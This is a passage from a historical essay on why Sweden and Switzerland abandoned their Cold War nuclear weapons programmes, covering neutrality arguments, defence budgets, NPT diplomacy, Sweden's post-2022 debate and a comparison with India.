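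At the start of the period, supporters of the bomb argued that a neutral country had to defend itself alone and so needed the strongest weapons. During the 1962 referendum campaign, the committee against the ban warned that renouncing nuclear weapons would undermine Switzerland's armed neutrality, and one of its press releases was titled "Wanting to be neutral means needing to be strong!" Opponents of the bomb also appealed to neutrality, but they understood it as a humanitarian duty.

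Official statements then moved closer to the opponents' arguments. When the government asked parliament in September 1963 to approve the test ban treaty, it wrote about the dangers of fallout and the country's humanitarian tradition. By 1967 Spühler was arguing that the effects of nuclear weapons made them useless even in a local war. In May 1969 he told members of parliament that Sweden regarded signing the NPT as the "duty of a neutral". The government was now using neutrality as a reason to renounce the bomb, eleven years after using it as a reason to acquire one.

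Jasper's account explains why one country could draw opposite conclusions from its neutrality, which Paul's does not. But public statements are uncertain evidence of why a government acted. Ministers may have adopted humanitarian language because they had already lost interest for other reasons. The files suggest that they were unenthusiastic from early on. In 1960, when official policy still favoured nuclear weapons, ministers would not even let the defence minister ask other countries about them.

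Swiss public opinion also does not seem to have turned against nuclear weapons before the funding stopped. In May 1963, 62 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to put the decision on acquiring them to a popular vote, and thirteen months later the government was paying for only one expert. The new understanding of neutrality fits the later steps better, from the defence concept of 1966 to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

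### Fighters, conventional forces and the welfare state

Cole's claim that Sweden could not afford a nuclear force alongside its welfare state and conventional forces is too strong if taken literally. The military's planners had estimated the cost at no more than 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years. That estimate may have been too low, as estimates for unfamiliar weapons often are, but Sweden could have afforded twice as much. It was a rich country and already spent over 4 per cent of its national product on defence.

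The claim is more convincing as a statement about priorities. Money for nuclear weapons would have had to come from other spending. The Social Democrats would not take it from social programmes, and the armed services were already competing with one another for funds. In January 1967 the government proposed to hold defence spending constant for at least the next year. Together with an earlier freeze on part of the previous year's money, this would bring defence spending below 4 per cent of national product for the first time in more than a decade. The government told the Supreme Commander to study the effects of lower spending but, Denney noted, excluded nuclear weapons from the study.

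Switzerland could also have afforded its programme. The physicists' uranium programme would have cost less over 35 years than the sum parliament approved in 1961 for 100 Mirage fighters. After the Mirage affair, lack of trust was a bigger obstacle than lack of money.

The Swiss army was also divided over how to fight, which affected the case for nuclear weapons. Officers in Zurich favoured a mobile defence, in which the army would counter-attack with strong air support, possibly on enemy territory. Officers in Basel and Bern wanted an area defence that would hold Swiss ground against an invader. Nuclear weapons had a place in the mobile defence but hardly in the area defence, which meant fighting among the Swiss population.

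The mobile plan lost aircraft and advocates because of the Mirage affair. In 1966 the government settled on a compromise that gave priority to conventional and territorial defence and required military planners to consider the needs of civilians. Zogg points out that this was hard to reconcile with using tactical nuclear weapons on Swiss soil.

Competition for money explains why the armed forces in both countries did not unite behind the bomb, but not why nuclear weapons lost out. If officers had still considered them indispensable, as Swedlund did in 1954 and the secret Swiss commission did in 1957, they could have given up some aircraft to pay for them. Their refusal suggests that they had come to think the bomb less useful, perhaps because American doctrine had changed or because they expected American help.

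### Norms and public opposition

A fourth explanation is that people came to regard nuclear weapons as something a respectable country should not have. The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee, whose book *Nonproliferation Norms* includes Sweden as a case, describes several ways such a norm can work. Some leaders become convinced that the bomb is wrong or useless. Others still see its attractions but want to avoid other states' disapproval. Others follow the example of countries they admire.

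In June 1961 the United States proposed Sweden for the enlarged disarmament conference in Geneva, partly because it expected a seat there to strengthen Swedish opponents of the bomb. In August 1963 a general representing the military leadership told the government and the party leaders that Sweden should not sign the test ban treaty if it wanted real freedom of action. The Conservatives had supported building the bomb, but their new leader, Gunnar Heckscher, supported the treaty anyway. Some Conservatives reasoned that Sweden could still build nuclear weapons later if the world became more dangerous.

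By December 1969, when parliament debated whether to ratify the NPT, no important group was still asking for a Swedish bomb. Conservatives and a leading Liberal now complained that the government was too soft on the superpowers. They wanted Sweden to threaten to leave the treaty unless the nuclear powers made a clearer commitment to disarmament by the first review conference. The majority rejected this as pointless.

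The strongest objection is that the international norm was still too weak to have caused the change. When Erlander changed his mind, between 1957 and 1961, no general treaty prohibited the bomb, and most observers expected it to spread. Swedish leaders also went on using their option as a bargaining chip, which they would hardly have done if they had thought a Swedish bomb unthinkable. In late 1962 Alva Myrdal and Torsten Nilsson, who had succeeded Undén as foreign minister, both said publicly that Sweden might acquire nuclear weapons if the superpowers could not agree to stop testing. In January 1967 Andersson, the defence minister, agreed with a newspaper editor that Sweden's freedom of action could put pressure on the great powers.

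Sweden's 1968 renunciation of nuclear weapons was conditional. That year's defence bill noted that the decision might change if such weapons became a normal part of small countries' armed forces. Cole regards the decision as a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

The norm against nuclear weapons is more plausible as a domestic cause in Sweden than as an international one. Thorsson's organisation, the churches and the petitioners made choosing the bomb politically damaging for the Social Democrats, whatever other governments thought. This pressure was already strong enough in 1956 to make Erlander postpone the decision. Domestic opposition fits the dates better than any international norm does, and it explains why politicians retreated before most of the officers did.

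Domestic opposition explains much less in Switzerland, where the anti-nuclear movement lost both its referendums. International expectations did affect the Swiss decision to sign the NPT. The foreign ministry feared isolation and condemnation if Switzerland stayed out, especially after Sweden signed. Switzerland eventually signed one day before West Germany. But the ministry also feared punitive measures, and Swiss companies worried that they might lose access to uranium and nuclear technology. It is difficult to separate Switzerland's concern for its reputation from its practical need to keep its power stations running.

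### Was restraint chosen or imposed?

Restraint is imposed when a government wants the bomb and others prevent it from building one. Austria had no choice, since the treaty that restored its independence in 1955 prohibited nuclear weapons. Sweden was under no such ban. It had uranium, people who could design a bomb, and enough money for a military reactor, and in 1960 American policy was to "discourage" a Swedish bomb, not to prevent one by force. The United States did take away the cheapest and least conspicuous route, which was to get plutonium from the reactors Sweden wanted for electricity. The Swedish government still made its own choice, but American policy had made a bomb more expensive and harder to hide.

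The Swedish government stopped the programme mostly by refusing to fund it. When Rapp, the Supreme Commander, made proposals, the government rejected them or referred them to a commission that did not act. Andersson said in January 1967 that he opposed a formal declaration that Sweden would not make nuclear weapons. Some newspapers reported that he thought it decisive that Sweden showed, "by not taking any steps", that it had no plans to build them. Avoiding a formal decision was convenient for a divided party because nobody had to lose a vote.

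Jonter lists several causes of the Swedish decision without saying how much each contributed, but their dates allow a rough ranking. Between 1955 and 1958, when support for a weapon was highest, the split among the Social Democrats and Erlander's handling of it prevented a decision to build the bomb. American fuel prices and the expectation of American help had their main effects later, and help to explain why so few people fought for the bomb in the mid-1960s, when the government let the option lapse. Without the earlier delay, these later factors might have come too late to affect the decision.

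The Swiss decision is easier to explain than the Swedish one because the Swiss government had never started on the expensive part. Several ministers were reluctant by 1960, and nobody could show them a bomb programme that was both clearly useful and affordable within existing plans. After the Mirage affair, a large request to parliament had no hope of success. Foreign pressure mainly explains why Switzerland signed the NPT, not why it did not build a bomb. Switzerland made its own decision as much as Sweden did, although stopping took less effort.

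### Sweden since 2022

If Sweden gave up the bomb only because it felt safe, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 should have put that decision in doubt. Sweden's first response was to look for allies. It applied to join NATO together with Finland in May 2022 and became a member in March 2024, which gave it a formal American promise where it had once relied on an inferred one. ICDS's *Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026), a study from an Estonian think tank, describes joining as the final step in a gradual move towards the West, which during the Cold War had included covert cooperation with the United States in case neutrality failed.

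A debate about nuclear weapons followed anyway. *Bloomberg* reported on it on 14 August 2026, and Zhuravliov (2026) summarised the article for the Ukrainian news site DSnews. That spring Sweden had agreed with France to cooperate on nuclear deterrence. The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told voters he was very afraid that democracies might give up their nuclear weapons while dictatorships kept theirs. The defence minister, Pål Jonson, said there were no plans to station nuclear weapons in Sweden, but that in a war the government would have to consider anything that might ensure the country's survival. Jimmie Åkesson, who leads the Sweden Democrats, the second-largest party in parliament, called for reviving the nuclear programme and considering a Swedish bomb.

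The public has not followed him. In a poll by the firm Novus in early 2026, about 17 per cent of Swedes supported developing Swedish nuclear weapons and 68 per cent were against. In 1965 the figures were 17 and 69 per cent. The questions may have differed, and the close match is partly a coincidence, but a Swedish bomb does not seem to have become more popular in sixty years, even after a major war in Europe. Swedes are less opposed to hosting allied nuclear weapons. In a 2025 Novus poll, 41 per cent supported this and 55 per cent were against.

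Critics of a Swedish bomb now disagree mainly about what to do instead. A commentator in International Policy Digest finds the case for a national programme weak because it would cause legal and political problems under the NPT and might bring economic penalties, and prefers nuclear sharing with Britain and France. Others reject nuclear deterrence altogether. Tytti Erästö, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argued at an event in the Swedish parliament on 11 November 2026 that it was unsustainable as a security strategy and carried risks for Sweden (SIPRI 2026).

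These events support the view that protection matters, since Sweden responded to a greater threat by seeking a guarantee and then a share in French deterrence. They also suggest that opposition to a national bomb now rests on more than a calculation about safety. Switzerland is a partial comparison, because it has felt the same shock but has not joined an alliance. According to *Breaking tradition*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, most members of a commission on Swiss security policy wanted to rethink neutrality fundamentally, but public support for neutrality remained strong.

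The Swedish evidence comes from a country that still has allies with nuclear weapons. A harder test would come if Swedes stopped believing those allies would defend them. ICDS already sees signs of a weaker link with the United States, and Sweden is again building other partnerships alongside NATO.

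## Did the programmes push others towards the bomb or hold them back?

Even without a finished bomb, the Swedish and Swiss preparations could have affected other countries in four ways:

- **Rivals' arsenals.** A nuclear power might enlarge its arsenal or change its targets.
- **Other would-be nuclear states.** A country without the bomb might start a programme, or speed one up, because a respectable neutral had one.
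- **Technology.** Swedish or Swiss knowledge might help someone else to build a weapon.
- **Treaties.** The programmes might make an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons more or less likely, or change its terms.

Each effect could also run in the opposite direction. A country that visibly held back might encourage others to do the same.

### Soviet reactions

The Soviet Union was the only nuclear rival either country had in mind, and it reacted to the Swiss declaration of July 1958 within days. Cerutti recounts that on 14 July Anastas Mikoyan, one of the most senior Soviet leaders, told the Swiss ambassador that the declaration meant the end of Swiss neutrality. The ambassador did not take the outburst literally, but he noticed that, for the first time since he had come to Moscow, a Soviet leader had not toasted peaceful and neutral Switzerland. He expected the Soviet foreign ministry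 to reopen its old file on Switzerland and look for signs of an alliance with the West. In August the news agency TASS warned that the Swiss government had brought its country into the zone where nuclear weapons would be used.

It is much harder to show that Soviet military plans changed. Stussi-Lauterburg cites Jan Sejna, a Czechoslovak general who defected to the West in 1968 and said that the Warsaw Pact's plans from 1963 onwards provided for a strategic attack on Switzerland as soon as a war broke out. This proves little about the effect of the Swiss nuclear programme, because Moscow already counted Swiss defence as part of NATO's and so had a reason to attack anyway.

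The programmes are even less likely to have affected the size of the Soviet arsenal. In 1963 the CIA listed eight countries, including Sweden, that could develop nuclear weapons within ten years. Its analysts judged that the spread they expected would almost certainly not upset the world balance of power in strictly military terms. West Germany worried Moscow more than any other non-nuclear country. Soviet diplomats used the prospect of a German bomb to pressure Finland, according to Tapio Juntunen's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama.

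### What Switzerland was waiting for

On 7 October 1958, three months after the declaration, the Swiss foreign ministry's lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, gave Sweden's ambassador a note explaining Swiss policy. The army would receive nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer maintain their monopoly. "The problem thus only arises once this monopoly no longer exists," he wrote, in Stussi-Lauterburg's translation.

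Few Swiss or Swedish documents link the country's own choice so plainly to what others did. Bindschedler was promising that Switzerland would not become the fourth nuclear power, but he reserved the right for it to become the fifth or sixth. He said only that Switzerland would have a decision to make once the monopoly ended, not that it would build or buy a bomb.

France tested its first nuclear weapon on 13 February 1960, ending the monopoly of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. A month later the Swiss chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, suggested approaching other governments. The defence minister, Paul Chaudet, set out the terms in a letter that Cerutti quotes. Any purchase of weapons would be strictly commercial, Switzerland would help to pay for French tests only if Swiss experts could take part, and it would consider helping to fund Swedish research.

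Max Petitpierre, the foreign minister, replied that other governments would accuse Switzerland of sabotaging the disarmament conferences then under way. He expected the three older nuclear powers to refuse. Worse, the Soviet Union alone might agree, to embarrass the Swiss. The government rejected Chaudet's plan on 5 April, although Petitpierre saw no harm in staying in touch with Sweden.

This is the best-documented case of reactive proliferation in either country. The officers responded to the French nuclear test just as the theory predicts, but the ministers above them did not, which shows that such a reaction can stop within the military.

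China tested a bomb in October 1964, becoming the fifth nuclear power, yet under the Swiss defence concept of June 1966, only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. By 1969 the planners were preparing for the collapse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a German bomb. Bindschedler's condition had been met twice over, and the government had replaced it with a more distant one. This suggests that ministers were using the condition mainly as a reason to wait. Nobody can tell whether they would have kept waiting if West Germany had built a bomb.

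### Sweden's example in Switzerland

If either programme encouraged another country to pursue the bomb, the most likely case is Swedish influence on Switzerland. Cerutti reports that Swiss supporters of the bomb cited Sweden in their arguments because it was also neutral and its research was more advanced. Hans Streuli, the finance minister who favoured tactical nuclear weapons, advised Chaudet to sound out the Swedes. When the Swiss air force was choosing between the French Mirage and the Swedish Draken, officers could hope that whichever country sold them the aircraft would also give some help with nuclear weapons.

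The Swedish programme made a Swiss bomb look more respectable, as we would expect if one country's nuclear programme encourages others. But the Swiss general staff had its own reasons for wanting a bomb, and the Swedish example did not persuade the ministers who controlled the money.

Sweden's later restraint had more visible results. In August 1963 the Swiss government debated whether to join the partial test ban. Bindschedler advised against it, and French diplomats supplied the Swiss embassy in Paris with arguments for staying out. Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, by then foreign minister, replied that other neutral countries such as Sweden had already signed and that Switzerland risked isolation if it refused, and his view prevailed. Sweden's signing of the NPT five years later put the same kind of pressure on Switzerland and ended any remaining hope of joint Swedish and Swiss work on nuclear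 technology, as Benno Zogg notes in his chapter in Lottaz and Iwama.

Both sides of the Swiss debate therefore drew on the Swedish example, but it was on the winning side of a cabinet decision only as an argument for restraint.

There is little evidence of influence beyond Switzerland. Irish diplomats, who were campaigning at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought Sweden occupied a "very special position" because it could make a bomb. They were relieved in November 1959 when the Social Democrats' committee postponed the decision. Their worry shows that a Swedish bomb might have damaged the campaign, but not that Swedish research was already pushing anyone else towards a weapon.

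American analysts did not describe such a case either. The CIA's 1963 estimate has sections on the consequences of the Chinese, Israeli and French programmes, but none on the Swedish one. The analysts reported fears in Europe that the French programme would encourage further proliferation and might lead to a German bomb.

None of these American, Irish and Swiss records shows a government moving towards the bomb because of Sweden or Switzerland. This leaves a gap in the case for contagion but does not disprove it, because a government influenced by the Swedish example would have recorded that influence in its own files.

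### Do nuclear dominoes fall?

Political scientists have also looked for reactive proliferation across many countries at once. They usually record whether each country was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons in each year. They then test whether any of these steps became more likely after a rival moved towards the bomb, allowing for other influences such as wealth, alliances and armed conflict.

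Philipp Blee​k's doctoral thesis, *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?* (2010), concludes that the spread of nuclear weapons to one country rarely leads others to acquire them. Nicholas Miller, in *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014), gives more weight to the danger, arguing that China's test did push other countries towards the bomb and that fear of a chain reaction led the United States to work harder to prevent one. The two views are compatible, because if that fear prompts outsiders to intervene, few countries will acquire the bomb even when the underlying pressure is strong.

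The CIA's 1963 list allows a crude check of the theory. The agency's analysts believed that China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try to produce a weapon. The other six countries on the list (India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany) had so far kept to peaceful nuclear work. Of these six, only India went on to build a bomb after China's test. That is a low rate, but India had a direct quarrel with China, so its case fits the theory.

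Tests of this kind reveal little about Sweden and Switzerland because they are designed to detect reactions between rivals. India had no reason to feel threatened by a Swedish bomb. The worry about a neutral democracy building a bomb was that others would copy it, which is much harder to measure. By Narang's count, about one state every three years since 1945 has made some effort to acquire nuclear weapons. If Sweden's example had led one more country to try, no statistical method could distinguish that country from the rest.

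### Knowledge and equipment

The contagion reading also predicts that a cautious programme will spread nuclear technology abroad. Swiss officials tried several times to share nuclear work with other countries, mostly without success. According to Zogg, early approaches to France, the Netherlands and Norway about developing nuclear technology together failed. Chaudet's 1960 plan got no further than the cabinet.

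In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for Swiss threshold studies, the one known case in which weapons-related knowledge may have crossed a border. Stussi-Lauterburg infers from the request that other countries were also preparing, at least on paper, for a breakdown of the NPT. He thinks an exchange of studies would have caused a scandal but would not have breached the treaty. West Germany had a far larger nuclear industry than Switzerland and hardly needed Swiss help to build a bomb, so if the attaché did get the studies, he probably learned more about Swiss intentions than about weapon design.

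The most dangerous thing Switzerland might have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons was a working centrifuge. In 1961 the CIA warned that centrifuges would need less electricity than existing methods of enriching uranium, would suit small plants and would be easier to hide. It expected that perfecting them would increase the number of countries able to afford a bomb. The Swiss general staff wanted to work on centrifuges, but the finance ministry's refusal in 1969 stopped it from going further. If the ministry had agreed, the Swiss programme might have made it easier for other countries to build weapons, even without producing one itself.

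Sweden later helped to restrict nuclear trade. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) describes it as one of the most active members of the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting countries agree on controls for nuclear materials and equipment. In the 1990s Sweden also helped Russia and other former Soviet states secure their nuclear facilities. Some of this work drew on the skills of people trained in the Swedish nuclear programme, but countries that had never considered a bomb joined the same groups.

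### Why Washington worried about a respectable bomb

American officials worried about a Swedish bomb far more than its military importance justified, partly because they thought it was closer than it was. In 1961 the CIA named Sweden and India as the countries most likely to follow France and Israel, and estimated that Sweden could test a device three to four years after deciding to. In 1963 it shortened this to two or three years, although Sweden's own planners had concluded in 1962 that they could not have a bomb until 1972. The Americans rated Swedish research and industry highly, and seem to have underestimated the country's trouble with reactors and reprocessing.

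The main reason was political. In the 1963 estimate, the analysts expected the harm from further proliferation to come from its political and psychological effects, from less predictable alliances, and from local quarrels that might draw in the major powers. A Swedish bomb could do as much political and psychological damage as a larger one. If a prosperous democracy with no enemies on its borders decided it needed nuclear weapons, almost any government could claim the same need, and opponents of the bomb in other countries would lose one of their best examples.

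The CIA's analysts also thought that opinion about the bomb in each country depended on hopes for international arms control. They wrote in 1961 that the prospect of a test ban would strengthen opponents of the bomb everywhere, while growing pessimism about disarmament could weaken them in countries such as Sweden and India.

Stussi-Lauterburg thinks the Swiss plans probably hastened the NPT by increasing American efforts to get a treaty, less because of Switzerland itself than because of the example it might set. He finds hints of American unease from 1961 on, and reports that American officials apparently heard about the physicists' study of 1963 while it was still in preparation, and were dismayed.

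He infers this from Swiss files, and the American estimates give it little support. The CIA put Switzerland among the unlikely candidates in 1961 and left it off the list of eight in 1963. If Swiss plans had been an important reason for the treaty, American analysts would probably have taken them more seriously.

China and West Germany also explain most of the timing of the negotiations, and Sweden was at most one of several countries that made the problem look urgent. For years the main obstacle was an American plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO allies, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. China's nuclear test in October 1964 changed American priorities. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric advised President Johnson to put non-proliferation first and back away from the shared force. Once the United States had dropped that plan,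 the superpowers could agree on a treaty text.

The United States proposed Sweden for the Geneva disarmament committee in 1961 partly because it feared a Swedish bomb.

### Ireland starts the treaty

By then Ireland had been campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons for three years. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that nuclear states not give weapons to others, and that the others promise not to acquire them. Mervyn O'Driscoll describes the campaign in his chapter in Lottaz and Iwama.

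The American ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, called Aiken's idea "a real bell ringer in international politics", but the US government opposed it because a resolution might prohibit the stationing of nuclear weapons on allies' territory, which it was then arranging. Aiken withdrew his draft after a vote on one paragraph showed that nobody was willing to vote against him. He came back every year with a new wording.

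| Year | What Ireland proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A statement that more nuclear states would increase tension | 37 for, none against, 44 abstentions |
| 1959 | A study of the problem by the disarmament committee of the time | 68 for; the Soviet bloc and France abstained |
| 1960 | Temporary, voluntary pledges by nuclear and non-nuclear states | 68 for, none against, 26 abstentions, including the United States |
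| 1961 | An international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons | Adopted without a vote |

Sweden voted for the 1958 paragraph, although it was working on its own option at the time.

Aiken succeeded partly because he conceded the points that mattered to Washington. He assured the Americans that they could keep weapons on allied soil and told the French that he did not mean to exclude them from the nuclear club. British diplomats quietly helped him with the wording. The Kennedy administration, which was more worried about proliferation than its predecessor, then persuaded the other NATO governments.

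Ireland's standing came from its neutrality, its past as a colony and its good relations with Britain and the United States. When the Geneva committee was set up, the Americans wanted Ireland to join, but Aiken declined because his ministry had no disarmament section and lacked the staff for long technical negotiations. From 1962 he left the details to the nuclear powers and kept urging them to hurry.

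### Myrdal in Geneva

Sweden had the staff that Ireland lacked. It took its seat in March 1962 as the only Western neutral among the eight members outside the alliances. Alva Myrdal led the delegation, which included Jan Prawitz, a research engineer from FOA.

The Swedish delegation's first task was the test ban. The Soviet Union wanted each country to check its own compliance, while the United States insisted on inspections by others and on a way of detecting tests from a distance, which it did not think existed. Myrdal reasoned that a proposal had to do at least two of three things to succeed: benefit both superpowers, break the deadlock and include an agreed system of control. Swedish scientists had concluded that tests could be detected from a distance, and her delegation tried to convince the Americans. Her husband, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, telephoned his friend Lyndon Johnson, then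 vice president, to tell him about the research.

The superpowers and Britain agreed on a partial test ban in August 1963. In his chapter in the same volume, Jonter calls it naive to credit Sweden alone for the American change of mind, since American leaders had learned the value of a treaty from the Cuban missile crisis. But he thinks Sweden and 29 other non-aligned states helped to break the deadlock. That may give them too much credit, because the treaty contained no inspections and left out underground tests, which are the hardest to detect. The superpowers therefore reached agreement mainly by avoiding the problem that Swedish scientists were working on.

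Myrdal had a harder case to make on the NPT. Sweden considered the Irish approach one-sided, because it asked countries without the bomb to give something up and left the nuclear powers free to build more. Sweden's alternative was Undén's plan for a club of countries without nuclear weapons. The General Assembly passed it on 4 December 1961, the same day as the Irish resolution, but only 58 countries voted for it, and the United States and most of NATO strongly opposed it.

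In 1965 Myrdal proposed combining a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons with a ban on all tests and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. The last two measures would have restricted the nuclear powers as well. Sweden and the seven other non-aligned members of the committee demanded that a treaty be accompanied or followed by steps to halt the arms race. The next year Myrdal compared the proposed treaty to an eleventh commandment against carrying nuclear weapons and asked, "why should it only be valid for some?"

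The superpowers rejected the package. Their identical drafts of August 1967 dealt only with the spread of nuclear weapons. Sweden then supported a Mexican proposal that the nuclear powers commit to negotiating on disarmament, and this became Article VI. Jonter counts the article as a Swedish success, though Sweden had wanted much more. Because the article sets no deadline and does not mention a test ban or fissile material, the nuclear powers gave up little by accepting it.

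### Switzerland on the sidelines

Swiss diplomats had hardly any part in negotiating the treaty, although the talks took place in Switzerland. The country belonged neither to the United Nations nor to the committee that held the talks. Well into 1965, the foreign and defence ministries had not settled which of them was responsible for the subject. In May 1967, three ministries formed a working group on the treaty. They took three months to agree on its members, and the group met twice in two years.

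From 1965 the Swiss got their news of the treaty talks from Sweden, and in November 1967 they sent a memorandum through the Swedes. They wanted limits on the superpowers' arms race, a guarantee that nuclear powers would never attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons, and enough signatories to make the treaty nearly universal. The response was friendly, but the treaty text was almost finished. A second memorandum, sent to the two superpowers in May 1968, had no more effect.

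### Did the weapons option add influence?

Sweden could claim three advantages from having come close to the bomb: its seat in Geneva, its technical knowledge and the value of its signature.

Sweden owed its seat partly to its weapons programme, given Washington's reasons for proposing the country. But the Americans also wanted Ireland to join, so a weapons option was not a requirement.

Technical knowledge is a stronger point. Jonter attributes the competence of Sweden's experts to the weapons programme, and Myrdal felt a duty to help other delegations that had "hardly any knowledge of these topics". In 1966 Sweden organised a conference on detecting underground explosions for countries without nuclear weapons, and in 1969 FOA opened a seismological station at Hagfors to monitor tests. Ireland could have done none of this. However, detecting a test requires seismologists and physicists,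 whom Sweden could have trained without planning 100 bombs, in a programme openly confined to defence and verification.

Sweden's signature mattered because a treaty against proliferation achieves little unless the countries able to build a bomb join it. This gave some force to Myrdal and Nilsson's warnings that Sweden might still acquire nuclear weapons. The warnings were part of what Jonter and Rosengren call a "double-track" policy.

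During the final bargaining over Article VI, the Americans had little reason to fear that Sweden would carry out its threat. By the mid-1960s Erlander had privately decided against the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *INR's Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016). In March 1967, five months before the superpowers presented their drafts, Denney reported to the secretary of state that a Swedish bomb had become less likely.

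Mexico, which had no weapons programme, proposed the commitment that Sweden supported. Lottaz and Iwama also stress the role of non-aligned countries outside Europe, most of which could not have built a bomb, and doubt that disarmament would have got as far in the 1960s with the European neutrals alone. Switzerland, which had declared an interest in nuclear weapons but had no seat, achieved almost nothing. Among these countries, influence depended more on a seat, competent staff and allies than on a weapons option.

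The option to build a bomb probably gave Sweden some extra influence, mainly through its experts. Using that option as a bargaining chip also had a drawback, because if countries that might build a bomb win concessions by holding back, others have a reason to put themselves in the same position.

### What would settle the question

Showing that the programmes pushed other countries towards the bomb would require a document from one of those countries. Yugoslavia, which stood outside the alliances and ran its own weapons programme, would be a good place to look, as would India and West Germany. A cabinet or general staff paper that cited Sweden or Switzerland as a reason to start or speed up work would be strong evidence, provided that money or orders followed. Soviet targeting plans from before and after July 1958 would show whether Mikoyan's anger had military consequences.

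The case for Swedish influence depends on whether American and Soviet records from the last months of negotiation, August 1967 to the spring of 1968, show that officials accepted Article VI to secure Sweden's signature. If they do, Sweden's weapons option won a concession that Ireland, which had no such option, could not have obtained. The option made no such difference if officials accepted the article because Mexico and the other non-nuclear states insisted on it.

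In 1961 the CIA thought Canada could test a nuclear device within one or two years of deciding to, sooner than Sweden, though Canada had never tried to build a bomb. If Canadian experts had as much say on technical questions as Swedish ones, after allowing for Canada's NATO membership, then Sweden's influence came from its science, not its weapons plans.

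## Other states that professed restraint

Sweden and Switzerland both ended their programmes without building a bomb, so these two cases alone cannot show whether cautious states usually do the same. A fairer test is to select states by how they behaved at the outset and then see whether they built a bomb. This section covers states that were neutral, non-aligned or publicly committed to disarmament, and that either worked on nuclear weapons or could have built them.

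India, Yugoslavia and Canada all meet this criterion. India built the bomb. Yugoslavia started a weapons programme twice and abandoned it both times. Canada never tried to build nuclear weapons, but it supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion. South Africa does not meet the criterion, because it never made disarmament part of its foreign policy, but it is a useful contrast as the only country to build its own nuclear weapons and then give them up.

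The rule also includes Egypt, which helped found the Non-Aligned Movement and considered acquiring nuclear weapons for years, and Japan, whose governments have long promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Neither country has built one. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably do so within months, but they see little public evidence that it plans to.

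### India

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister from 1947 until his death in May 1964, was one of the best-known advocates of nuclear disarmament. In 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, he called for a halt to all nuclear testing. In 1957 he told parliament that India would not make atomic bombs even if it could, and he promised on behalf of future governments that it would never use atomic energy for evil purposes. But the promise could not bind his successors, and his own earlier statements had been less definite. In 1946 he said he hoped Indian scientists would use atomic energy constructively, but added that India would defend itself by every means it had if threatened. Two years later he told Indian legislators that he did not know how to separate peaceful from military atomic work.

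Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, designed it to allow both civilian and military use. Canada supplied a research reactor, later called CIRUS, which started up in 1960 and ran on natural uranium with American heavy water. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In 1964 Indian engineers completed a plant near Bombay to separate plutonium from the used fuel. India then had a suitable reactor free of foreign inspection and a working reprocessing plant, a combination Sweden never managed to obtain.

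In February 1963, while Nehru was still in office, Indian diplomats told the Yugoslav embassy in New Delhi that if China tested a weapon, "India too will be forced to construct the bomb", and that India could make one of the Hiroshima type within six months. Marko Miljković, in his chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, found the exchange in the Yugoslav diplomatic archives. The six-month claim was a boast, since the reprocessing plant was not yet finished. But the remark shows that India's restraint depended on China's, much as Swiss restraint in Bindschedler's 1958 note depended on the three-power monopoly.

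China tested its bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. The new Indian prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, responded by letting Bhabha's scientists begin theoretical work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, whereas Swiss ministers had done nothing in response to the French test. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, and Bhabha's successor disliked the project, so it advanced slowly.

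India opposed the NPT on the grounds that it made the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. Sweden's Alva Myrdal had made the same objection, but Sweden signed the treaty and India did not. According to Miljković, India also wanted to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. Around the same time, Indian diplomats in New York assured their Yugoslav colleagues that India would not develop them.

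On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert, and the government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had studied using nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals, and the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. But such a device could also destroy a city, so the label described only India's stated intention.

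Narang does not count the 1974 device as a weapon, because it was too large and unstable for military use. Levite and Dalton place India at the threshold before the test and think it probably stayed there until the late 1980s or early 1990s, when it began to manufacture weapons. India had no arsenal for about fifteen years after showing that it could cause a nuclear explosion.

Indian leaders kept campaigning for disarmament until they decided to build the bomb. In June 1988 the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, presented the United Nations with a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2010. Narang dates the start of India's sprint for the bomb to 1989. In May 1998 a newly elected government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee tested five devices in three days and declared India a nuclear-weapon state.

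India is a hard case for the view that delay leads to restraint. It was a democracy, its leaders had thought carefully about the weapon, and it postponed the decision for longer than Sweden did, yet it tested in 1974. One possible explanation is that India's delay was much less open than Sweden's. Only a handful of people took part in the decision to test, and Indian opponents had no comparable public debate in which to organise. But FOA's technical work was secret too, and if openness made the difference, delay is not enough by itself.

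Narang argues that a threat gets a government interested in the bomb, while agreement at home determines whether it goes ahead. India faced a nuclear-armed China from 1964 but took another 25 years to reach that agreement. India and Sweden therefore look more alike than their outcomes suggest, because both spent years divided. Sweden ended up with hardly anyone in favour of the bomb, while in India the supporters won. They probably won in large part because India had fought wars with two neighbours, one of them nuclear-armed, and had no great power's promise of nuclear protection.

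### Did India push Pakistan towards the bomb?

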